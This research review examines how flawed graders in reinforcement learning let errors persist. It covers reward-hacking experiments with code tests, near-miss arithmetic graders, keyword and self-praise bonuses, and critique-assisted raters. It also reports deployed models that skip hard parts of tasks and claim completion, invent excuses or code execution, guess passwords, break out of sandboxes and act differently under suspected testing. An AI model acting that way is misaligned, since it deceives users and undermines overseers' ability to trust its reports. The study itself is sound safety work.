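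Their defence of hiding the passage from the reward model is reasonable, since a rater who never opens the spreadsheet is in much the same position. Hiding it from the model being trained as well is harder to defend, because a company that asks for a report on a survey normally supplies the survey.

### What remains of the result

The programming task is better evidence, though it also has problems. The experiment cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. Chandna and colleagues would nonetheless be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the effect. There were only ten raters, and the increase in their error rate was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049).

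Comparing the two programming runs helps test the claim that errors persist when feedback misses them. Correctness barely changed when the reward depended on two easy tests, but rose when it depended on the full set. So training could reduce some of these errors, but did not when the grader missed them. The reading task provides little evidence about persistence, because the model usually lacked the information it needed to answer correctly.

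Neither task provides much evidence for crowding-out. Correctness did not clearly fall, and the design did not make careful work compete with anything the grader could see.

The selection claim still has the most support, because raters accepted more wrong outputs in all three runs. But the reading result comes from a setting where persuasion was the only way to raise the score. The programming result may show selection only in its arithmetical sense. Training against two easy tests removes the bugs that such tests reveal, and raters who also write easy tests accept programs with the bugs that remain.

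### The natural gaps in a test suite

Wen and colleagues made their programming grader weak on purpose. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied existing gaps in the widely used test suite for MBPP, a set of short Python problems with about three tests each. A later project, MBPP+, added roughly a hundred more tests per problem.

Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on 250 of the problems, using the original tests to set the reward in one condition and the extra tests in the other. Each condition had five runs of 400 steps, and everything else was the same. Zhang then used the extra tests to score both versions on 292 new problems. Zhang fixed the main analysis in advance, including the rule that a difference below 1.5 percentage points would count as small.

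The model trained on the extra tests finished 0.20 points ahead of the one trained on the original tests, and a gap above 0.75 points is unlikely given the data. Yet the original tests had rewarded many faulty programs. Training scores were 8.4 points higher with the original tests, and about 15% of the programs they accepted failed the extra tests. Some of those failures came from flaws in the extra tests. Zhang reviewed all 2,821 such programs and classed 48% as wrong, down from 69% in an earlier version of the audit.

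The share of accepted programs that failed the extra tests barely changed during training, from 14.5% in the first quarter to 15.2% in the last. It also did not grow in longer, 800-step runs with two other small models, although the test for growth was sensitive enough to be convincing for only one of them. Samples from the untrained models already contained most of the same wrong outputs. Zhang concludes that the weak tests let existing mistakes through and that the model did not learn new ones from them.

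That is evidence against a general tendency for missed errors to multiply. A flat rate fits the claim that missed errors persist, but these may have been capability errors, since training with a better grader hardly reduced them. Over all of training, about 50.4% of programs passed the extra tests when those tests set the reward, and 50.0% passed both sets when the original tests did. The model may have been too small, or the training too short, to fix these bugs under any grader.

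The experiment was also unlikely to show much difference. Even the better-graded model improved by only two to three points on new MBPP problems, so a 1.5-point gap would have been at least half of that improvement. The original suite was also a decent grader overall. The reported pass rates imply that it accepted about one wrong program in five, which gives a J of roughly 0.8, and the theory of Rad and colleagues would predict only a modest slowdown at that level.

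An average can also hide damage on particular problems. Before training, Zhang sampled programs from the untrained model to find problems whose tests accepted wrong ones. On these problems, 46% of accepted programs failed the extra tests, compared with 2% on the rest. In 12% to 14% of the groups that contained an accepted program, every accepted program failed the extra tests, so training encouraged only programs that probably had errors. On new problems with weak tests, the model trained on the original suite did 1.6 points worse than the other. With a second model, the difference was 1.4 points in the opposite direction.

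Zhang also asked two much stronger models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiMo-v2.5-Pro, to judge programs without running them. Each comparison paired a correct program with an incorrect one that had passed the original tests. DeepSeek scored the correct program higher 89% of the time when the small model had written both, but only 62% of the time when DeepSeek had written them. MiMo's rate fell from 79% to 64%. Having each model judge the other's programs made little difference, so the drop does not seem to come from models favoring their own work. The errors that weak tests miss may be harder to detect when a stronger model makes them, though two judges on one set of problems are weak evidence for a general rule.

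### Near misses and magic words

A gap in a test suite does more damage when the model can easily learn to produce errors that fall within it. Egashira and colleagues built such gaps into a grader for sums like 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps under each version of the grader, then tested both models on 500 new sums.

| What the grader got wrong | Qwen accuracy | OLMo accuracy |
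|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| Nothing | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepted half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejected right answers with a common formatting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepted answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepted any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepted any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The near-miss grader is the most relevant to subtle errors because it catches large mistakes but misses small ones. The models improved under it at first, but by about step 50 almost all their wrong answers were close enough to pass. Nearly every answer then earned the same reward, which left the models few differences in reward to learn from, and accuracy levelled off.

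This is some of the clearest evidence for the claim that these errors persist. The same models reached 86% and 94% when trained with an accurate grader, so most of the remaining mistakes were avoidable. Even before training, Qwen got 86% of the sums right at least once in sixteen attempts, so it already had much of the skill, and training with an accurate grader made it use that skill reliably.

In a further test, the grader accepted near misses on only one side of the correct answer, either too high or too low. It accepted fewer wrong answers than before, but the models did worse, particularly OLMo. Accepting errors on only one side seems to have pushed the models' answers steadily in one direction. A grader's overall error rate would not have predicted this.

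Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model, sometimes lost accuracy under the near-miss grader instead of levelling off. It avoided a decline only when the grader's tolerance was as tight as 0.01%. Egashira and colleagues suggest that this model could already get close to the right answer, so the reward did not push it to be exact. The decline looks more like crowding-out than persistence, since errors became more common. But the experiment does not show what, if anything, the model gained by being less exact.

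The keyword results are more dramatic, but we can learn less about carelessness from them. Rewarding "Certainly" mostly led the models to open with that word and then do the sum as usual. Rewarding "python" led them to write something like computer code and make up its output, which ruined their arithmetic. The tuned model never wrote "python" to begin with, so the same gap in the grading did it no harm. When the grader accepted the "python" answers only half the time, training went almost normally.

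The pattern held in repeated runs and with a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. But graders rarely have a flaw that a single word triggers every time.

### Mistakes that many tasks share

Theory leaves open whether a test that catches an error on some tasks also discourages it on others. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) examined this with a transformer of about 100,000 parameters, small enough that they could calculate the probability of every possible answer. It learned to multiply pairs of numbers from 2 to 9. For each of the 64 problems, the grader accepted the right answer and one wrong answer.

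Each of the 64 problems had one wrong answer that the feedback accepted, and the experiment varied only how many problems shared the same one, from none to all 64. Before reinforcement learning, about 13% of rewarded answers were wrong. Afterward, the average over ten runs was 2.5% when each problem had its own accepted wrong answer and 16% when all the problems shared one. True accuracy was 97% and 84%, respectively.

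The algorithm compares rewards, so a mistake scores below average on a task where it is marked wrong, and training makes it less likely. Because all tasks share one set of parameters, some of this reduction carries over to tasks where the mistake would have been marked correct. The effect disappeared when each problem had its own copy of the model.

They derive a rough rule for this influence. Let *u* be the share of a mistake's occurrences that fall on tasks where the grader accepts it, weighted by how strongly those tasks affect one another, and let *V* be the model's pass rate over all tasks. Then

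push on the mistake from shared learning ∝ u − V

Suppose 80% of a model's wrong denominators occur in reports that the grader accepts. While the model passes only 60% of its tasks, that rate is above average, so this training pressure makes wrong denominators more common. Once the model passes 90%, the pressure makes them less common. A subtle error might therefore spread early in training and recede later. This comparison covers only one of several influences of similar size, so it can't predict the final error rate.

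Whether accepted mistakes became more or less common also depended on the training settings. Under GRPO, the share of rewarded answers that were wrong fell by 10 percentage points when each problem had its own accepted mistake and rose by 66 when all problems shared one. It switched from falling to rising when about 27% of problems shared the same accepted mistake. With ordinary training at a higher learning rate, the shared mistake spread in all ten runs. At even higher rates, mistakes accepted on only one problem also became more common.

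A final experiment compared two repairs that each stopped the grader from accepting the same number of errors. Removing the error that every problem shared led to 98.7% accuracy, while removing scattered errors led to 90.9%. The gap grew to 38 points at a higher learning rate. The training score was at least 97% of its maximum in every case, so a developer watching it would not have seen a problem.

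Li and colleagues suggest that this could explain why earlier studies disagree, since each gap in the MBPP tests is specific to one problem. The fit is imperfect, because under their theory such isolated errors should decline, but Zhang found that they stayed flat. The wrong answers that Li and colleagues studied were also identical strings that they had planted in the model beforehand, whereas dividing by the wrong total produces a different number in every survey. Nobody has measured how far a correction on one survey would carry over to the next.

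### A bonus for self-praise

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen3-4B to follow detailed instructions and answer medical questions, using an AI judge with a rubric to score its answers. A second judge added 0.5 to the score whenever one irrelevant feature appeared. This bonus was large, since an answer counted as successful if its ordinary score was above 0.5.

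The feature was either a particular set of words, a fixed format, a phrase of blessing, or explicit praise of the answer. The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight combinations. In those runs, the score with the bonus kept rising while the score without it levelled off or fell. The table gives results on separate benchmarks for each kind of task.

| Training | Instruction following | Medical answers |
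|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7 | 42.8 |
| Rubric only | 33.3 | 47.4 |
| Bonus for certain words | 27.3 | 44.4 |
| Bonus for format | 27.3 | Not exploited |
| Bonus for blessings | Not exploited | 43.2 |
| Bonus for self-praise | 23.7 | 36.1 |

Self-praise did the most harm, leaving the model worse on both tasks than before training. The rubric score still counted, so the best strategy was to write a good answer and then praise it. The model evidently didn't find that strategy, a result that resembles crowding-out.

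But the benchmarks measure overall quality, not careless mistakes. A sentence of self-praise can break an instruction about length or format, which would lower the score even if the model made no careless mistake elsewhere. Some of the affected models also kept their scores on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark that uses an AI judge. Wang and colleagues suspect that this judge also rewarded those habits. If so, a developer could miss the damage.

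The model began exploiting blessings in medical answers after about 68 steps, but self-praise only after 460 or more. It adopted features sooner if they tended to appear in good answers early in training, probably because training was already reinforcing everything in those answers. After the model found the format bonus, its use of the format increased slowly. When asked directly, Qwen3-4B could produce the format only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features.

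### Why the outcomes differ

The arithmetic experiments isolate the effect of the pattern of the grader's mistakes better than any comparison between studies. Training with a grader that accepted half of all wrong answers at random lowered Qwen's score by about three percentage points, while training with one that reliably accepted near misses lowered it by sixteen.

The harm a poor grader does also depends on how much the model could learn from an accurate one. Accurate grading raised Qwen's arithmetic score from 21% to 86%, so a poor grader could prevent a large gain. The programming models in Zhang's study gained a few points at most. When a weak test suite appears to do little harm, the reason may only be that training wasn't improving the model much.

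Results also depend on whether the model could have answered correctly. Accuracy on one reading task did not change when the passages were missing, but rose by 23 points when they were restored. A gap in the grader matters only if the model produces outputs that the grader misjudges, and the tuned model never produced "python". Subtle errors are worrying because models already make them without encouragement, so they meet this condition.

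None of these experiments began with errors that the model had shown it could avoid by taking more care. Near misses in arithmetic come closest, because the models often got the same sums right on another attempt. Zhang's programs contain ordinary bugs, but it is unclear whether the models could have avoided them. The keyword and self-praise experiments measure how a model exploits a grader that rewards a false sign of quality, such as the word "Certainly". This is a different problem from a grader that misses an error, such as a wrong denominator.

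The crowding-out claim is the least well tested, since no study varied how much checking is penalised. A direct test would train a model on survey reports with and without a length penalty, in each case using either a grader that catches wrong denominators or one that misses them. If the claim is right, wrong denominators should become more common only when the grader misses them and length is penalised.

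## Deployed models: polished work that hides gaps, and what might cause it

Released models make many mistakes that they can point out when asked. The training experiments mostly lacked such mistakes. But users can't see how a developer trained a model or retrain it with a better grader, so their reports describe the mistakes without testing what causes them.

The most detailed account comes from Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the Redwood Research post in April 2026 after working mainly with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. On large, loosely specified tasks, Opus 4.5 regularly left parts undone and then said it had finished. It tended to skip parts that were difficult and hard to check with a program. Its closing message was often a long list of completed work, sometimes with tick marks, that played down or didn't mention what it had skipped. In one small research project, it skipped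 substantial parts without saying so, although Greenblatt had told it to be thorough. He never saw these models tell a direct and clearly deliberate lie.

### A refactoring job that looked finished

Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert some Python code to asynchronous code, which can do other work while it waits for a slow operation. He also wanted to be able to interrupt the program at various points. The model wrote a plan that listed the changes and included testing.

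The model then added asynchronous versions of most functions but left the program running the old ones. It built none of the interruptions and tested nothing. The existing tests still passed, because they ran code that the model hadn't changed. In its summary, the model called this an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for backward compatibility.

Greenblatt tried a few things, and they didn't work. He asked the model how the new code worked, and it didn't mention the missing parts. It didn't say that it hadn't carried out the conversion until he asked. He then told it to delete the old versions and make everything asynchronous. It did part of this, again without mentioning the rest, and he had to ask several more times whether everything was done.

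A grader that relied on the existing tests would have given this work full marks. A reader checking the model's explanation for false sentences might not have found any either, because the old versions did remain. The survey report could mislead in the same way by stating that 48% of all customers who returned the survey plan to renew, which is true but isn't the figure the company wanted.

Another user described similar problems in a comment on the Redwood Research post. The user wrote that Opus 4.6 had never completed a refactoring job that touched more than about 100 places in the code. Several times a week, it also broke a test and then claimed the test had already been failing, almost never checking whether that was true. Sometimes it rejected the proper solution to a problem as too slow or expensive and wrote a patch instead. When the user insisted on the proper solution, the model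 usually finished it in less time than the patch had taken. If the user remembers correctly, the model could have implemented the proper solution from the start.

We can't tell from these accounts how often ordinary users run into such problems. Greenblatt often gives models very hard tasks and leaves groups of them to work for long periods without supervision. On some of these tasks he saw Opus 4.6 cheat well over half the time, for example by presenting mostly simulated results as real. He expects far fewer problems when someone works closely with a model on ordinary programming. Some people told him that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, oversold its work less but was also less competent on loosely specified tasks.

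### When a model names the flaw as soon as someone asks

Greenblatt found that asking a model "did you complete the full instructions?" usually got an immediate no. This is the most useful diagnostic in his account, because a model that can identify a flaw when asked must have been able to find it.

In one case, Greenblatt had models build a set of questions that each required combining two facts. For example, a question might ask where the director of a certain film was born. But the questions gave away the intermediate answer, which in this example would be the director's name. When he asked to see some of the data, the model showed him a neatly formatted sample and raised no concerns. When he asked whether there were any issues, it identified the problem immediately.

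Failing to mention a flaw like this is a careless error, but the flaw itself may be a capability error. A model might recognise that its refactoring is incomplete but be unable to finish it.

The wording of the question affects how much the answer proves. "Do you notice any issues?" reveals little about the flaw, so a specific and correct reply is good evidence that the model can find it unaided. Asking whether the model really converted the code reveals the flaw, and the model might agree just because the user sounds doubtful, as sycophantic models often do.

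Even an open question can prompt false alarms. Greenblatt once asked a model to look for issues in work that had none, and it kept asking him which issue he was hinting at. Suppose a model reports a gap in 90% of unfinished jobs and 10% of finished ones. Its J, the difference between the two rates, is 0.8, and its answers are informative. If the second rate is 70%, J is only 0.2, and most of the model's apparent honesty is a reaction to being asked. Greenblatt doesn't give the false-alarm rate, but he could confirm the particular flaws that the models named, which matters more in any single case.

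It is harder to tell whether the model had noticed the flaw before it was asked, because the question may have prompted its first proper check. The strongest evidence that a model had noticed comes from a job setting up new computers, in which the setup script printed errors showing that the setup had failed. The model reported that the task was done, and described the failure only after Greenblatt found that the computers didn't work properly and asked about it. The errors were in the output of a command the model had run, so it didn't need a new check to find them.

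Asking a model why it did something is less useful. When Opus 4.5 cited time constraints that didn't exist, Greenblatt questioned it, and it agreed that it had been looking for an excuse to stop. He gives this answer little weight because the model probably can't observe its own reasons well. Its answer may be no better than another model's guess from the same record.

A denial doesn't prove that a model can't find a flaw, either. In April 2025, the research lab Transluce reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 often claimed to have run code, though it had no tool for doing so. When asked for a random prime number, it described checks it said it had carried out. When the user pointed out that the number wasn't prime, it blamed a copying mistake. In another conversation, it claimed to have run the code on a laptop outside ChatGPT.

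Transluce suggested several causes, including training that rewards a correct final answer however the model reached it. Another was that o3 had no access to its reasoning from earlier turns. If so, it had no record to consult when someone asked how it had got an answer, which would partly explain why it invented an explanation. It could still have replied that it didn't know, or that it couldn't run code.

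More recent models have also given false answers when questioned. One commenter on the Redwood Research post cites a case that Anthropic published about Claude Mythos Preview. The model had never started a subtask, but when the user asked why the subtask was taking so long, the model invented technical details and warned that checking would cause further delay. Anthropic drew its examples from various versions of the model, so this may not have been the released version.

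### Grading, limits on length, and ability

Greenblatt thinks the main cause is how developers grade hard-to-check tasks in training. If a grader notices a failed attempt more readily than a missing one, a model gets a higher reward by skipping the difficult part and not mentioning it. He sees a similar pattern when models test their own code. They avoid running a whole program from start to finish, even when he asks them to, and prefer narrow tests that are almost sure to pass. He guesses that models learned to avoid producing failed tests because those tests coincided with low rewards in training. A model with that habit might check that the percentages in a survey report add up to 100 but never recompute one from the raw data.

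For many of his examples, he can't tell whether the model lacked the ability or wasn't seriously trying. He also doesn't know how much of the problem would remain if developers graded their current training tasks perfectly. He describes a jumble of habits that models learned because making work look successful was rewarded in training, and he doesn't suspect deliberate sabotage.

Anthropic's training has accidentally rewarded other kinds of shortcut. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, describes training tasks that began at a login screen but supplied no password. Models earned rewards by guessing common passwords. Anthropic had checked the tasks beforehand with older, weaker models, which hadn't found some of the shortcuts. About half of its computer-use training environments encouraged or allowed such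 behaviour.

On new tasks without this fault, every Claude model Anthropic tested tried to guess passwords every time. This is consistent with a habit spreading beyond the tasks that rewarded it, which Greenblatt's explanation also requires. But because every model did it, the test can't show how much the faulty tasks contributed. Guessing a password is also a different failing from writing a misleading summary.

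OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o shows a more direct link between a reward and a behaviour. The updated model flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. OpenAI said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, together with other changes, had weakened the main reward, which had kept flattery in check. The update had done well in OpenAI's standard tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update.

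Unlike Greenblatt, OpenAI knew what it had changed, although it had changed several things at once. The correction also depended heavily on millions of people being able to see the flattery and complain about it. A wrong denominator in one company's survey report would probably not cause a public outcry.

Limits on length may also explain unfinished work. A model's context window is the amount of text it can handle at once. Opus 4.5 had a window of 200,000 tokens and often finished just before filling it. If training cut off long attempts and scored them as failures, or penalised length directly, stopping early would have earned more reward. Opus 4.6 has a window of a million tokens and left fewer tasks badly incomplete, and Greenblatt attributes most of the improvement to the larger window. But it still tended to stop early, after about 500,000 to 700,000 tokens, so lack of space can't be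 the whole explanation.

These limits might explain why a model stops before finishing, as the crowding-out claim predicts when care lowers reward. They don't explain why it then reports the job as done, since admitting a gap takes only a sentence. Explaining that would require a grader that scores an admitted gap lower than a hidden one. Similarly, the reward models that Fein and colleagues tested gave lower scores to answers that expressed doubt.

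Models may also have learned to oversell their work in pre-training, because people often stress what went well when they write. Another commenter compares the models to employees, who can win promotion by seeming more competent than they are. Researchers could test whether the habit predates reinforcement learning by giving a model the same half-finished project before and after that training and comparing its summaries. Yao and colleagues' comparison for sycophancy pointed to post-training, but overselling might have a different origin.

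Some of the failures surely come from limits of ability. Greenblatt often saw models respond to a hard task by quietly relaxing its requirements, typically in a way that made the result worthless. He attributes this partly to models not understanding the task. In a reply to the Redwood Research post, Wei Dai distinguishes models that don't try very hard from models that try and make innocent mistakes. Dai suggests that the innocent mistakes may be the more serious problem for safety research because they are harder to notice. People can spot a lack of effort even on easy tasks, and they already complain about it.

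The distinction also limits what the diagnostic can find. Even an honest model will answer that the work is fine if it can't see the flaw. If models named fewer flaws when asked, their work may have improved, or the only flaws left may be ones they can't recognise.

An AI company employee replied that he now thinks these behaviours are somewhat more common than he once did, but that they look like learned habits rather than a strategy. He argues that this makes them easier to detect and measure than deliberate attempts to escape oversight, and Greenblatt largely agrees that current models aren't scheming. This is reassuring about the models' aims, but a learned habit can make a report just as wrong as deliberate deception can.

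### Whether people could have caught the gaps

Evan Hubinger of Anthropic argues in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that people can still understand what current models do by reading through their work. Some records are so long that it helps to have another model assist, but he thinks this is because the models do so much, not because any of it is beyond human understanding.

The refactoring job fits this view. A quick trial showed that the code didn't work, and comparing the code with the plan would have revealed the rest. Raters who never compare the two could still miss many errors. If Hubinger is right, developers could catch most of these gaps in training by paying for more thorough checks.

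That remedy works less well for the tasks that worry Greenblatt most, where experts often disagree and checking the work may be nearly as hard as doing it. A careful reader would notice if a research plan ignored half of the instructions, but might not be able to tell whether the plan was any good.

### Signs of improvement since April 2026

Greenblatt thought there was about a 70% chance that the problems he described would be greatly reduced within a year, or at least no longer be among the main obstacles to using models. He gave about a 45% chance that they would almost disappear. He was more confident that models would stop quitting early for no good reason than that they would stop overselling. He thought similar problems would very likely persist on work that is very hard to check.

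His complaints were mostly about Anthropic's models, so the company's later measurements may show whether anything changed. In one test, a model has to summarise a coding session in which tests fail and features are missing. Digital Applied (2026) quotes the results from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which came out in June. The September card reports how often a model's final account of a training task contradicted what it had done. For the November models, Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) gives results from tasks set in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off area the model is supposed to stay inside. Most of these tasks were impossible without leaving it.

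| Measure | Earlier models | Later models |
|---|---|---|
| Dishonest summaries of a failed coding session | Sonnet 4.6: 65.2% | Opus 4.8: 3.7%; Fable 5: 4.6%; Mythos 5: 6.0% |
| Training tasks with a final account that contradicts the work | Opus 4.6: 0.59%; Sonnet 4.6: 0.46% | Mythos 5.1: 0.18% |
| Tasks on which the model used passwords or files from outside the sandbox | Mythos 5: 39%; Mythos 5.1: 21% | Mythos 5.2: 3.1% |

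All three rates have fallen a lot. A commenter noticed a change even sooner, finding that Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released days after Greenblatt's post, was less likely to solve only part of a problem.

But a grader can identify all of these failures by comparing a model's words or actions with a clear record. The second measure counts only clear-cut contradictions. It would probably miss the "additive approach" summary, because the model really had kept the old functions. Some of the drop could therefore come from models describing gaps in less plainly false terms, as the selection claim would predict. According to Digital Applied, Mythos 5 was more likely to present a real bug as a design decision than to report it as a bug.

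Anthropic also runs about 4,100 simulated sessions with each model and has another model score its behaviour. Mythos 5.1 was less likely than earlier models to claim falsely that a task was complete. It was broadly similar to other recent models on several other measures of misleading users, including leaving out important facts and failing to disclose its own lazy or bad behaviour. If the scores are accurate, false statements have become rarer while omissions have changed little. We would expect this if the persistence claim is true, since omissions are usually harder for a grader to see. However, the scores are averages over very varied scenarios, many of which gave the model nothing to disclose, so they could hide a modest improvement.

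Anthropic's June card also describes problems its staff encountered when using Mythos 5. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026) summarises what Anthropic found in 886 real work sessions. The model skipped checks that would have taken almost no effort and presented guesses as facts. The summary attributes these failures to poor judgment, honesty and diligence rather than a lack of ability. Skipping an easy check is close to the definition of a careless error. However, a collection of failures doesn't establish how common they are.

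The simulated sessions don't closely match the way Greenblatt works. Anthropic acknowledges that they have limited coverage of very long tasks and groups of cooperating models, the conditions in which he saw the worst behaviour. Greenblatt also objects to comparing models on a fixed set of tasks. Misbehaviour is most common near the limit of what a model can do, so a more capable model may look more honest just because the same tasks have become easier for it.

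Models may also behave differently when they suspect a test. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, examines a measure based on the internal activity of Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the simulated sessions, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1, a judge found signs that the model was treating the session as a test and that this had influenced a real choice. As cheema points out, Anthropic says little about how the suspicion changed the model's behaviour. If it made the model more careful to report its failures, the simulated sessions would understate how often it leaves them out in ordinary use.

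Judgments of quality, which are harder to check, remain a weakness in the newest models. Zvi Mowshowitz's review *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) quotes Anthropic's findings from an exercise in which people used Mythos 5.2 on two difficult scientific problems. Most of them thought they couldn't have finished in the allotted 16 hours without it. But Anthropic found "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as citing research that was only loosely relevant and treating minor variations on existing work as new. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the same model, before its release, took 30 hours to turn the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check line by line. A proof checker rejects every invalid step, but no comparable program checks whether an idea is new. The contrast fits Greenblatt's explanation, but judging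 novelty may also just be harder to learn, and these results can't distinguish the two explanations.

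## What happens when graders are helped to see more errors

If errors persist through training only because graders miss them, helping graders see those errors should make the errors rarer, even if the model gains no new ability. If the model instead makes errors because it can't do better, graders who see more of them will mark down more of its work, but the work won't improve much.

A full test of helping graders has two steps. The first is to check whether the help raises J, meaning that graders reject more wrong outputs without rejecting many more right ones. The second is to check whether training on the better verdicts lowers the model's error rate. The main studies of human raters cover only the first step.

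### Critiques that show raters where to look

In an early test at OpenAI, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues asked raters to find as many flaws as they could in short summaries of stories and articles (*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, 2022). Some raters also saw up to eight critiques written by a language model. To measure detection, the researchers had people write misleading summaries, each with a flaw that was deliberately hard to spot. Raters found that flaw 27% of the time on their own and 45% with critiques.

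The people who had planted the flaws also checked the raters' other criticisms. They judged about 73% valid when raters had no critiques and 71% when they did. But raters with critiques made more criticisms, so the number of invalid ones rose from roughly 0.2 to 0.4 per summary. All these summaries had a flaw, so we can't tell from the figures how often critiques would lead a rater to reject a good summary, and we can't work out J without knowing that.

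Raters gave model-written summaries lower scores when they had critiques to read. Unaided raters found something to criticise in 54% of these summaries and gave an average score of 5.6 out of 7. Raters with critiques found something to criticise in 78% and gave an average of 4.9. Most of the extra criticisms were minor, often about something the summary had left out.

The same model wrote both these summaries and the critiques, so any flaw it correctly pointed out was a careless error. Saunders and colleagues also found signs that models could recognise a flawed summary without being able to explain the flaw, and this gap didn't clearly shrink as models got larger. Critiques may therefore show raters only some of the errors a model can detect.

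In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to criticise code. Contractors put subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and recorded each one, so that they could tell whether a critique had found it. CriticGPT caught many more of these bugs than experienced contractors did, although the contractors spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review. It also reported imaginary bugs much more often. Contractors who started from its critiques wrote more complete reviews than contractors working alone. They reported fewer imaginary bugs than CriticGPT alone, but more than unaided contractors.

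Longer critiques caught more real bugs but also reported more false ones, and this trade-off can cancel the benefit for training. Suppose critiques lead a rater to reject 45% of survey reports with a wrong denominator, up from 20%. If false criticisms also lead the rater to reject 30% of correct reports, up from 5%, then J, the difference between the two rates, stays at 0.15. McAleese and colleagues didn't know which balance would produce the best model, because finding out would have required collecting separate ratings and training a separate model for each balance.

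OpenAI's researchers also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a rater had called "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, reviewers who saw the critique agreed 24% of the time that it substantially lowered the answer's rating. Reviewers without critiques gave "flawless" answers similarly low ratings only 6% of the time. The comparison favours the critic, because the 24% covers only answers it had flagged. Still, the critic found hundreds of errors that OpenAI's ordinary rating process had missed.

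Neither study trained a model on the improved ratings. McAleese and colleagues assumed that better bug detection would produce a better model. They said it might not, because a critic may remove some of the raters' biases while adding consistent ones of its own, which a model can learn to exploit.

### When help spreads the model's own mistakes

A much larger study suggests that some kinds of help make raters worse at catching a model's errors. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgments from 416 raters on 3,957 questions. The questions covered subjects such as factual claims, unsafe plans by AI agents, and whether a model was lying. The majority answer of three raters counted as the committee's answer to each question.

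One group of raters had no help. A second group saw three candidate answers from Claude Sonnet, in random order, with a short reason for each. A third group worked with Gemini, which split the question into subtasks, filled in the parts it was confident about and left the rest to the rater. The researchers then compared each assisted committee's answers with those of the model that had helped it.

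| Questions | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| All, with Sonnet's candidate answers | 62.5% right | 61.7% right |
| Only those Sonnet got wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| All, with Gemini's subtasks | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| Only those Gemini got wrong | 36.2% | 21.8% |

Overall accuracy barely changed because raters did better on the questions that the model got right, by 7.3 percentage points with Sonnet's help and 11.5 with Gemini's. Sonnet was right on 65.3% of the questions, so the improvement there added about 4.8 points to the committees' overall accuracy, while their worse performance on the other questions subtracted about 5.6.

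This tradeoff is bad for training. If a developer accepted the model's answer whenever the committee gave the same one, and every question had two possible answers, J would fall from about 0.13 to 0.04 with Sonnet's candidates and from about 0.14 to 0.11 with Gemini's subtasks. The real values may be higher, because when a question has more than two options, a committee can reject a wrong answer without knowing the right one. A developer who looked only at the raters' overall accuracy would see almost no change.

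Raters seem to have adopted the model's answers instead of using them to check their own. When Sonnet's top candidate was wrong but another on the list was right, only 11% of the raters who picked an answer from the list chose the right one on a set of questions about lying models, and only 16% did on a set about emotional conversations. Raters couldn't see which candidate Sonnet ranked highest, so they weren't simply deferring to its ranking. The wrong answer may have come with a more persuasive reason, or it may have been the one people would have chosen anyway.

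Gemini was meant to leave the uncertain subtasks blank for raters to complete. On the questions about cultural knowledge, however, it filled in 96% of the subtasks, and in 86.5% of sessions it left none blank. Reading a finished answer takes less independent thought than producing one, as the puzzle-solvers who followed a chatbot's wrong advice also showed.

Shi and colleagues call these comparisons observational, so other differences between the conditions may explain part of the fall. Also, on two sets of questions, the models under test had web search but the helpers did not. On one of those sets, which tests factual accuracy, the committees' overall accuracy was 26.3 points lower with Sonnet's candidates. On questions about bias and fairness, it was more than 30 points higher with either kind of help.

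In the OpenAI studies, critiques helped raters find flaws, perhaps because a critique gives a rater a reason to disagree, whereas a list of answers gives them something to agree with. But the tasks, raters and models differed too. Shi and colleagues recommend testing help that offers evidence without a verdict, or that appears only after the rater has committed to an answer.

Keeping raters' judgments independent would be valuable because people and models make different mistakes. On 12.7% of all questions, unaided committees were right and Sonnet was wrong, so someone who always knew which of the two to trust would reach 78.0% accuracy. The researchers tried to choose between them using measures of confidence, in 260 configurations. Even the best rule for each configuration was on average 0.3 points less accurate than always trusting the more accurate source.

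### A critic that trains alongside the model

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) carried out both steps in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, using an AI judge instead of human raters. They trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics problems. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, read each solution and judged whether the final answer was right. The judge had no access to the known answers, and its parameters stayed fixed.

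In one version of the training, the model wrote a solution and then, as a critic, wrote a short case against it. The judge read both before deciding. The critic's reward was one minus the solver's. For comparison, the researchers trained the model directly on the known answers.

| What set the reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with critic | 74.7% |
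| Known answers | 77.3% |

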